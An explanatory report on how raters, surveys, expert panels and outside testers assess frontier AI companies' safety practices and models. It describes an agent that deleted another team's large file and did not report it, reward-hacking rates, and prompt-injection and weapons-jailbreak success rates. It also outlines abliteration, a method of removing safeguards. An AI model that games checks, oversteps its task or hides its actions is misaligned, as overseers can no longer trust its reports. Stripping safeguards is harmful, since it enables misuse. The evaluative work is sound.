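To earn a point, a company has to disclose something specific. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had targeted in the later stages of training. A company that claimed outsiders could reproduce its safety tests had to release the code and prompts.

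Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them. They settled the rest by discussion and sent every company its draft scores, including those that had submitted nothing. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators, and their final scores were nearly ten points higher than their draft scores. Some of that rise probably came from companies disclosing new facts and some from the researchers correcting their own mistakes. A rating that companies had no chance to answer is therefore likely to be somewhat too low.

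The index also gives credit for some explained gaps. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used, because it rented the computers, can earn the point by saying so and naming the firm that holds the figure. If a contract forbids disclosure, a company that is clear about the contract generally also gets the point. This is a sensible way to treat one innocent reason for silence, because it rewards the company for revealing that the contract exists.

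The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95. It was in the top group with Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, and the three averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, with xAI and Midjourney scoring 14 each.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't. Open companies may be more willing to write one, but a report also lets a company publish facts that no search could have found. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in.

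A developer that refuses to fill in a rater's form can still publish a lot. OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic had disclosed almost everything OpenAI had, plus other information. OpenAI was ahead on only two indicators, one about rewards for people who report flaws in its models and the other about how long it keeps users' data. If the researchers had scored non-respondents as zero, Anthropic would have tied for last.

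The researchers wrote reports for only some of the companies that sent none. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and Stability AI never replied to their invitation. Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Apple, Baidu, Adobe and 01.AI declined, and none of these nine companies has a score. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. These explanations are almost no help in judging how the companies manage risk. A company can therefore avoid a poor score by declining, unless the researchers consider it important enough to write the report themselves.

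Filling in the answers narrows the range of possible scores, even for a rating of practices. Suppose a thorough search settled four of Company A's seven unknown indicators and found that it meets two of them. Its possible score would then run from 40% to 70%, instead of from 20% to 90%. The three indicators still unknown would be a problem for anyone rating Company A's practices, but not for a transparency index. If an indicator measures whether a company has disclosed something and it hasn't, zero is the correct score.

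But the index is a poor guide to how well companies manage severe risks, because only a small part of it covers that subject. Five indicators deal with a model's risks and five with safeguards added in the later stages of training. A few others are relevant, such as whether the company discloses its risk thresholds. Another 34 concern what goes into building a model, including data, computing power and labour, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can meet nearly all of the indicators and stay in business, but it isn't evidence that IBM is better than Anthropic at preventing a catastrophe.

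The index gives points for releasing a model's weights and for describing its architecture in detail. DeepSeek could earn those points without having tested for any dangerous capability, so its place in the middle group does not show that it is safer than xAI.

### Counting releases with safety results

Researchers can also count the models that have published safety results instead of grading companies. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies included Moonshot, which SaferAI and the transparency index had not scored. According to The Indian Express, the firm found published safety results for only 31 of the models, or 3.6%. For nine of those, the results were available by launch.

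The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the remaining 13, the companies had presumably published something about safety, but no result that met the firm's definition.

SemiAnalysis's definition was fairly strict. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), it required a figure or a substantive conclusion about a particular model. The result could concern harmful output, attempts to get round safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company tests its models did not count. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and red teaming. Outsiders can't check a statement like that against any particular release, so it was reasonable to exclude it.

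The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a model. SemiAnalysis included 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not apply a main model's results to other sizes and versions of that model. Suppose one company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes safety results for the largest, while another releases only the largest size and publishes results from the same tests. The first company would have results for 10% of its releases and the second for 100%, although a reader would know just as much about the most capable model of each. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies' safety by these percentages, because they name and count their versions differently.

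The count also gives a small research model from 2021 the same weight as a leading model from 2026, though hardly anyone would expect a biological weapons test for the small one. The 3.6% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of dangerous Chinese models that have been tested. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That finding is more informative about the models that matter most for severe risk, and it can't result from developers releasing extra sizes of a model.

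Chinese companies may still have run such tests privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has run safety tests too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the institute's July 2025 evaluation of fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. But according to the newsletter, the institute has anonymised most of its reported results. Anonymous results would be missed by a count that requires a named model, and they are of little use to someone deciding whether to install one of these models. When a model has no result, somebody may therefore have tested it and withheld its name.

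SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major models, so they would probably score higher on their most capable models. But they and other American companies have also released many smaller or specialised versions, and the same strict rules might give them a low percentage too. The count is good evidence that Chinese developers publish very few safety results, but it can't show how much of the shortfall is specific to China.

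### Why raters rank companies differently

The table compares the SaferAI grades that Chow reported with the later scores from Stelling and colleagues and from Wan and colleagues. "No score" means the rater left the company out.

| Company | SaferAI, October 2024 | SaferAI, frameworks only | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moderate (2.2 out of 5) | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | Weak | 33% | Middle group |
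| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | Very weak | 21% | Middle group |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 16% | 14 out of 100 |
| Mistral | Very weak | No score | Bottom group |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No score | No score | Middle group |
| Microsoft | No score | 18% | No score |
| Cohere | No score | 8% | No score |
| Z.ai | No score | No score | No score |

Z.ai has no score in any column, though it has developed leading Chinese models and signed the Seoul commitments. A reader who consulted only these ratings might not notice that the company was missing.

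Raters disagree on whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks higher. In SaferAI's later study, Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's scored 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on a much wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher in July 2026, giving it a C and Meta a D+.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each rater reads. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments to work out how a catastrophe could happen. It describes particular scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, and the capabilities that would make them possible, and gives more detail on monitoring models after deployment. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases that give the company discretion, such as "may be updated if deemed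 necessary". Raters with a broader scope also give credit for safety research and model cards, which SaferAI's later study excluded. Meta's framework could therefore have been slightly better even though Google DeepMind had the better overall record.

SaferAI's ratings also suggest that a developer's score depends on which documents are read. In 2024, when SaferAI read all public documents, it rated Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta "very weak". When it read only frameworks, Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind. The criteria also changed between the two ratings, so the choice of documents may not explain the whole reversal.

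Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is too small to mean much. Meta scored higher on identifying risks, analysing them and governance, while Google DeepMind led by 27% to 20% on treating risks, which includes the safeguards themselves. SaferAI weights the four groups equally. If it gave double weight to treating risks, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. No set of weights is obviously correct, and a reader who cares most about safeguards could reasonably prefer the double weighting.

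Individual scoring judgements can also affect close rankings. Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between a 25% mark and a 50% mark isn't always sharp. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three such changes in Google DeepMind's favour would erase Meta's lead, but changes that small would not close the gap between OpenAI, second with 33%, and G42, third with 24%. Readers can put some trust in gaps that large, at least as a comparison of documents, but should treat companies a point or two apart as tied.

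AI Lab Watch's fifteen-point gap between the two companies is too large to come from a few borderline marks. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI use different scales, so it is a coincidence that both give Google DeepMind 20%. An average of their percentages would have no clear meaning, because one rater scores a single document and the other scores a broad set of practices.

xAI scored poorly in SaferAI's first ratings, in SaferAI's later study and in the transparency index. All three relied on what xAI had published, and a company that publishes little will tend to score poorly with any rater who works from its documents. Because their evidence overlaps, the three low scores are much weaker evidence about xAI's actual practices than three independent inspections would be.

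## Company surveys and expert panels

A rater who can't find something in a company's documents can ask the company. The Future of Life Institute does this for its AI Safety Index, then gives the answers and the public evidence to a panel of outside experts for grading. For the Summer 2026 edition, it sent a questionnaire to nine companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, so the panel graded them without survey answers.

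### How the index works

The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
- Current harms (9) covers benchmark results, privacy, military use and the record of serious incidents.
- Safety frameworks (4) follows SaferAI's criteria.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
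- Governance and accountability (4) is mostly about whistleblowing.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models, voluntary pledges, incident reporting and lobbying.

The Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and benchmarks. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and practices.

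The staff arranged all this by company in grading sheets and gave them to seven volunteer reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers gave each company a letter grade for a domain rather than for each indicator. A written scale described roughly what each letter meant, but the Institute did not set weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer could therefore base a risk assessment grade mainly on outside testing, while another could give more weight to rewards for people who report flaws. Not every reviewer graded every domain.

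The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Answered survey | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
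| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | No | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it gets a C in the table, although the Institute calls it a C+ in one passage. xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- starts at 0.7.

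An F in a domain doesn't mean that every reviewer gave an F. Mistral's overall score is 0.33, so its six domain scores add up to about 2. Its D- for information sharing can account for less than 1 of that, so its scores in the other five domains, all F's, must average about 0.2 or more, and some reviewers evidently graded it above an F there.

The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. If five reviewers graded xAI in one domain and one of them changed an F to a C, xAI's domain score would rise by 0.4 and its overall score by about 0.07, enough to turn its overall F into a D-. The difference between an F and a D- therefore deserves little attention. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is ten times that 0.07 change and much harder to attribute to one reviewer.

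The panel also has a point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. This probably helps to explain why no company scored above a C+. It should have less effect on the companies' ranking, though it may have hurt Mistral, whose leaders the Institute criticises for playing down the risks. One of the information-sharing indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures its opinions rather than its openness.

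### What a survey answer adds

Some of the survey answers would have been very hard to get any other way. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests only after it had deployed the model broadly among its own staff. It gave them at most two to three weeks of continuous access, and let some of them use a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish their findings before the release. These answers are much more informative than a system card that names the testers and quotes a favourable sentence from each.

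According to the grading sheet, Meta followed the opposite order, finishing outside tests before broad internal use. The Institute's summary of the domain omits Meta's answer and describes OpenAI as the only company to have disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use.

Google DeepMind has a policy on how staff can report concerns, which it shared with the Institute through the survey. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Google DeepMind's safety framework doesn't mention any such channel, so a rater who read only the framework would have had to give the company no credit on this point.

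The survey matters most for companies like Z.ai that have no published framework. Z.ai said it has a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The team's stated job is the immediate safety of products rather than severe risks.

Z.ai also said that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing its model. For Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the grading sheet records only no public mention of such tests. All four companies nevertheless got the same grade for risk assessment, an F. Z.ai's F is based partly on something the company confirmed, but DeepSeek's is too harsh if it commissioned tests privately.

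Companies that return the survey don't necessarily explain everything. The sheet on outside testing does not specify whether Anthropic's testers depended on the company financially, or whether they finished before its staff began using the model. OpenAI named three testers with which it has no financial ties: METR and the British and American government institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ in that domain.

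### What reviewers saw for a silent company

For most of the companies that did not answer, the reviewers had very little evidence on severe risks. The grading sheet on dangerous capabilities covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. For DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, all five entries read "Not Mentioned". The entries on how these three companies draw out a model's full abilities in testing are blank. By contrast, Anthropic's entry on biological and chemical weapons lists five kinds of test, one involving eleven outside experts.

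xAI's case was different. It didn't answer the survey either, but it had published a model card for Grok 4.1 with results on biology, cyberattacks and deception. Reviewers complained of "gaping holes" in its tests and still gave it a D-, which was better than Z.ai's F. In this domain, a thin public document was worth more than a completed questionnaire.

News reports filled some of the other gaps, though unevenly. In the governance domain, reviewers read about Alibaba's retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. They had hardly anything on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some wrote that there was "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. The lack of reports is weak evidence of good governance, because employees with no safe way to complain may never come forward.

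Alibaba got a D- for governance despite a documented case of retaliation. The other three companies had no documented cases, but each got an F, including Z.ai, which had answered the survey. The Institute doesn't explain why Alibaba scored higher.

Still, the five companies that answered the survey all rank above the four that did not. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. As with the transparency index, more open companies may be more willing to answer, and answers also give reviewers more to credit.

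The index also directly rewards companies for answering the survey, because taking part is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, a company that got full marks for taking part instead of none would gain 0.4 in that domain and about 0.07 overall. That overall gain is more than enough to explain Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it stopped answering. However, reviewers also had new evidence that its image generator had produced sexualised pictures of people, including children, on a huge scale. The drop can't be put down to silence alone.

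### How consistently the panel graded silence

In the safety frameworks domain, the Institute's written scale assigns an F for "No credible framework" and a D for a weak one. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all lack a published framework, so on a strict reading all four should have failed, but Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-.

The Future of Life Institute says companies without a framework earned some credit because they had signed general safety commitments and because reviewers recognised dedicated safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba. The commitments can't explain why Z.ai and Alibaba were scored differently from DeepSeek and Mistral, since DeepSeek had signed the same Chinese commitments as those two companies and Mistral had signed the Seoul ones.

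The sheet for this domain supports the second reason only for Z.ai, whose survey answer describes its team. Most entries are the same for all three Chinese companies and quote the commitments they signed, and the entry for Alibaba's safety team reads "Not applicable". The Institute reports elsewhere that Alibaba has two teams, one for its Qwen models and one for security, so reviewers may have learned about them from another sheet or already known. DeepSeek may have had a similar team that nobody mentioned.

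The difference in scores may also be smaller than the difference in letter grades. Since the Institute rounds down, an average of 0.69 is an F and 0.70 is a D-. Without the numerical scores for each domain, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers saw a real difference between DeepSeek and the other two.

The comparison with xAI is harder to defend. xAI had published a framework with numerical limits for some risks, and it got a D, one step above two companies with no framework. Reviewers had good reason to give it a low grade, because the framework doesn't specify who decides on a release or what happens when a model exceeds a limit. But readers might reasonably expect a larger gap between a poor framework and none.

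Another inconsistency, possibly a clerical error, appears in the sheet on current harms. Alibaba's row contains survey answers about emergencies, although Alibaba did not answer the survey. The answers describe a 24-hour duty roster, at least one full drill in the past year, and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours. They are probably Z.ai's, since the Institute credits Z.ai with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" in its findings. If the reviewers relied on the sheet as written, they may have credited Alibaba with another company's work.

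### Evidence that doesn't need the company's cooperation

The current harms domain depends least on what companies choose to disclose, because outside researchers had run standard safety benchmarks on eight of the nine companies' models, and journalists and courts had documented incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in this domain, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, which ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba overall, got a D-.

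Of all the companies' models, Alibaba's had the highest average score, 0.98 out of 1, on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark of harmful and discriminatory output. Z.ai's scored highest, 0.94, on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. Mistral's model was last on both, with 0.67 and 0.40, so the panel's low opinion of Mistral is based on more than missing documents.

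Meta's new model, Muse Spark, had no results on any of the four sets of benchmarks in the index. Meta's D- seems to come mainly from its record of incidents. Reviewers cited reports of sexual chatbot companions and a New Mexico jury's order that Meta pay $375 million, after finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. These incidents are serious, but they reveal little about how Muse Spark behaves. Outsiders are also more likely to learn about Meta's failures than about Z.ai's, because Meta's products have an enormous number of users and American courts can force it to hand over documents.

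Even the benchmark results have gaps, which affect the averages. On a group of six tests from the Center for AI Safety, where lower scores are better, Alibaba's average is 56.3 and Google DeepMind's is 57.7. But Alibaba has no result for the test that measures how easily an attacker can misuse an AI agent, so its average covers only the other five. Z.ai scored 75.8 on that test and DeepSeek 90.9. If Alibaba had scored within that range, its average would have been between 59.6 and 62.1, which is worse than Google DeepMind's.

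The sheet gives Google DeepMind's model 0.00 on HELM Safety's test of social bias, but the model's reported average of 0.87 is correct only if that test is excluded, so the zero is probably a missing or failed result. A reviewer who took it literally would have concluded that the model failed the bias test completely. A true zero would have lowered the average to 0.70, close to Mistral's.

Good results on these benchmarks don't show that a model is safe from severe misuse. One of the Center for AI Safety's tests measures whether models refuse hazardous questions about virology, and lower scores are better. Z.ai's model scored 98.4 and Alibaba's 99.5, which apparently means that they refused almost none of the questions. Google DeepMind's also scored 99.5, while Anthropic's scored 42.3. Z.ai and Alibaba may deserve their C- for everyday harms even if they have done little about biological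 weapons.

This domain is also relevant to Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open-weight models. In its statement to Axios, Mistral also said that models anyone can examine are a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. One indicator in the index does work against open release, because it assesses whether a company prevents users from training away a model's safeguards. However, the privacy indicator favours companies whose models people can run on their own machines.

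### Taking companies at their word

The survey supplies some information that companies haven't published, but the Future of Life Institute cannot verify what individual companies tell it and assumes that their official reports are true. It calls this a significant limitation. The index also leaves out some important subjects. For example, it doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

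Some answers are more credible than others. OpenAI said that outside tests finished after broad internal use, and Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests. Both answers are probably true, because neither company had anything obvious to gain by giving them. Google DeepMind said its payments to testers never depend on their conclusions, but any company would want to say this, and readers would need to hear from the testers before relying on it. Z.ai's figure of about ten safety staff falls in between, because a company could easily count generously, but a number that small does little to improve its image.

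The Institute publishes the responses in full, so employees and journalists can contradict them. It also compares policies with conduct where it can. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Reviewers can make this comparison only when somebody outside the company finds out what happened.

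### The G7's questionnaire

Governments have also tried a questionnaire. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a reporting framework in which those organisations describe how they follow the code. It publishes their reports but does not grade them. The Future of Life Institute counts filing a report as one of its information-sharing indicators.

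Organisations answer the G7's questions largely in free text, which makes the answers harder to compare. The Institute's survey seems to offer fixed options for some questions. When it asked how much outside testers could use a model, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered that limits were "elevated but capped", so a reader can see that the three companies did much the same thing. If the companies had described their arrangements in their own words, one might have given exact limits, another might have written that testers had appropriate access, and a third might have discussed only who the testers were. The reader couldn't then tell whether the third company had set no limits or had just left them out of its answer.

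Free-text answers let a company describe a practice that the questionnaire omits, or explain why a question doesn't suit its business. The best design would probably combine fixed options with room to explain.

In September 2025 the OECD published a review of the reports, *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito. It covered twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and much smaller firms. The review found that large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society. Large companies also have more people to write such reports, so some of the difference may be in how well they describe their practices.

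Filing is voluntary. The reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may add useful details, but outsiders already had plenty of material on these companies. The OECD's review doesn't include developers that ignore the questionnaire, whereas the Institute's panel grades developers whether or not they answer.

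## Testing models without the developer's help

Outsiders can test the models a company has released even if it ignores their questionnaires. Anyone with an account can send requests to a model and record what it does, and anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it directly. The results don't depend on the company's honesty or on how much it publishes. But they describe only the model, so a rater has to infer from its behavior how the company manages risk.

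### What outsiders can test

Testers can use a public interface to measure a model's abilities, for example by asking it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They can find out which harmful requests the model refuses and whether jailbreaks get around the refusals. They can also run it as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, and watch how it behaves in a simulated workplace.

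The developer still controls much of what these testers see. If the service doesn't answer a question, they often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The developer can also change the model without telling anyone, close a tester's account, or record the test questions and train on them.

If a model's weights are open, testers can run a fixed copy on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) to find out what others could get it to do with some work. They can also remove its safeguards. In a common method called abliteration, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern that accompanies refusals, and edit the weights to suppress it. Testers can also examine the model's internals for signs that it has recognised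 a test or is withholding information.

Outsiders can therefore run the deepest tests on models from some of the least documented developers. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and Moonshot all release weights, and none had a published safety framework when raters last checked. NVIDIA's page for Moonshot's Kimi K3 lists the size of the training data, how Moonshot collected it and the properties of the test data as "Undisclosed", yet any researcher with enough computing power can fine-tune K3. OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more but keep the weights of their leading models private. Developers that publish little and also keep their weights private are the hardest to assess.

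### Gray Swan's tracker

The American security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. It collects many of its attacks through public competitions. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave, and 2.8% of the attempts worked.

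Gray Swan runs a benchmark that measures reward hacking, in which a model passes the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

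The table combines figures from the tracker with figures from two other sources. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the figures for Anthropic, and Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) gives those for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
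| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot also had double-digit rates. The small differences at the top deserve little weight, because a single scenario could account for the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least half the scenarios.

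Deciding what counts as cheating can also be hard. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can record when a model takes one. This makes the count more trustworthy, though it will miss any shortcut that nobody planted.

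Cheating on a file-storage task is far from catastrophic, but Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar, argues that it is worth measuring because training often teaches models to cheat. A model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work, and it might then also cheat where the stakes are higher. This is plausible, but the benchmark measures only low-stakes cheating.

Another benchmark covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, attacks succeeded against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5%. The rates were 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

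Whitehead explains that the 64.7% and 2.3% rates are for an attacker who gets up to 15 attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance of working, those rates would correspond to about 7% and less than 0.2% per attack. Whitehead also reports that open-weight models generally did worse. This may be partly because the developer of a closed model can surround it with filters.

The tests most relevant to severe risk measure whether jailbreaks can get help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan has run them on 54 models. A single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the 2.9% rate, someone who tried 50 times would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, unless the company noticed and closed the account. FAR.AI,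 a research nonprofit, started a separate public ranking of safeguards in July. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a hundredfold gap between models.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies that it ranks. It sells pre-release testing to frontier developers, according to its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Fakti.bg reports that Gray Swan introduced 12 of the 17 benchmarks together with NVIDIA. The tracker's changelog mentions a "Meta credit" on the reward-hacking benchmark, which suggests that Meta contributed to it. Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan founder, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The changelog also lists results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". This is apparently Gray Swan's own modification, so the company may be grading its own work.

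Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with its methodology. *Our Norms*, from another evaluator, Apollo Research, is a good standard for judging any such policy. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result. It takes no grants or investments from the companies it tests outside its testing contracts, and it bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. Such rules prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but an evaluator still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with its customers.

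NVIDIA's results are somewhat reassuring about the test's reliability, because its model did very badly on prompt injection and was also the easiest to break in the November competition. OpenAI's first place on reward hacking is harder to check. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

### Government evaluations of Chinese models

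The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested Chinese models since 2025. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release.

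In May 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's private tests placed it closer to the older GPT-5, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported. DeepSeek had improved on cost, with V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests.

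CAISI fully describes its methods in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its staff downloaded the model's weights and ran them on CAISI's own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. They checked their setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark results. They then ran public benchmarks and private ones that Z.ai could not have trained on.

GLM-5.2 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark than on one of CAISI's private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The tasks differ, so the larger gap doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public problems in training, but the public scores alone would not have shown it.

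Z.ai had published no results on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking (CAISI's word for successful prompt injection). CAISI tested all three. It found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks, presented without malicious framing, that involved building attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

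GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. Attacks that an automated system had tailored to the model did eventually work, though they took longer to succeed than against the other open-weight models. Z.ai had therefore left out at least one result that would have reflected well on it, and a rater who assumed the worst about every gap in its documentation would have been wrong about this one.

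CAISI's results apply to the model when run from downloaded weights. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, which may have extra filters, and warns that safety results there could differ. The downloaded version matters more for severe misuse, because an attacker who wanted to avoid filters would use it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, evaluates Moonshot's Kimi K3. It was published on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3 and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the same Chrome software, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target,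 the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

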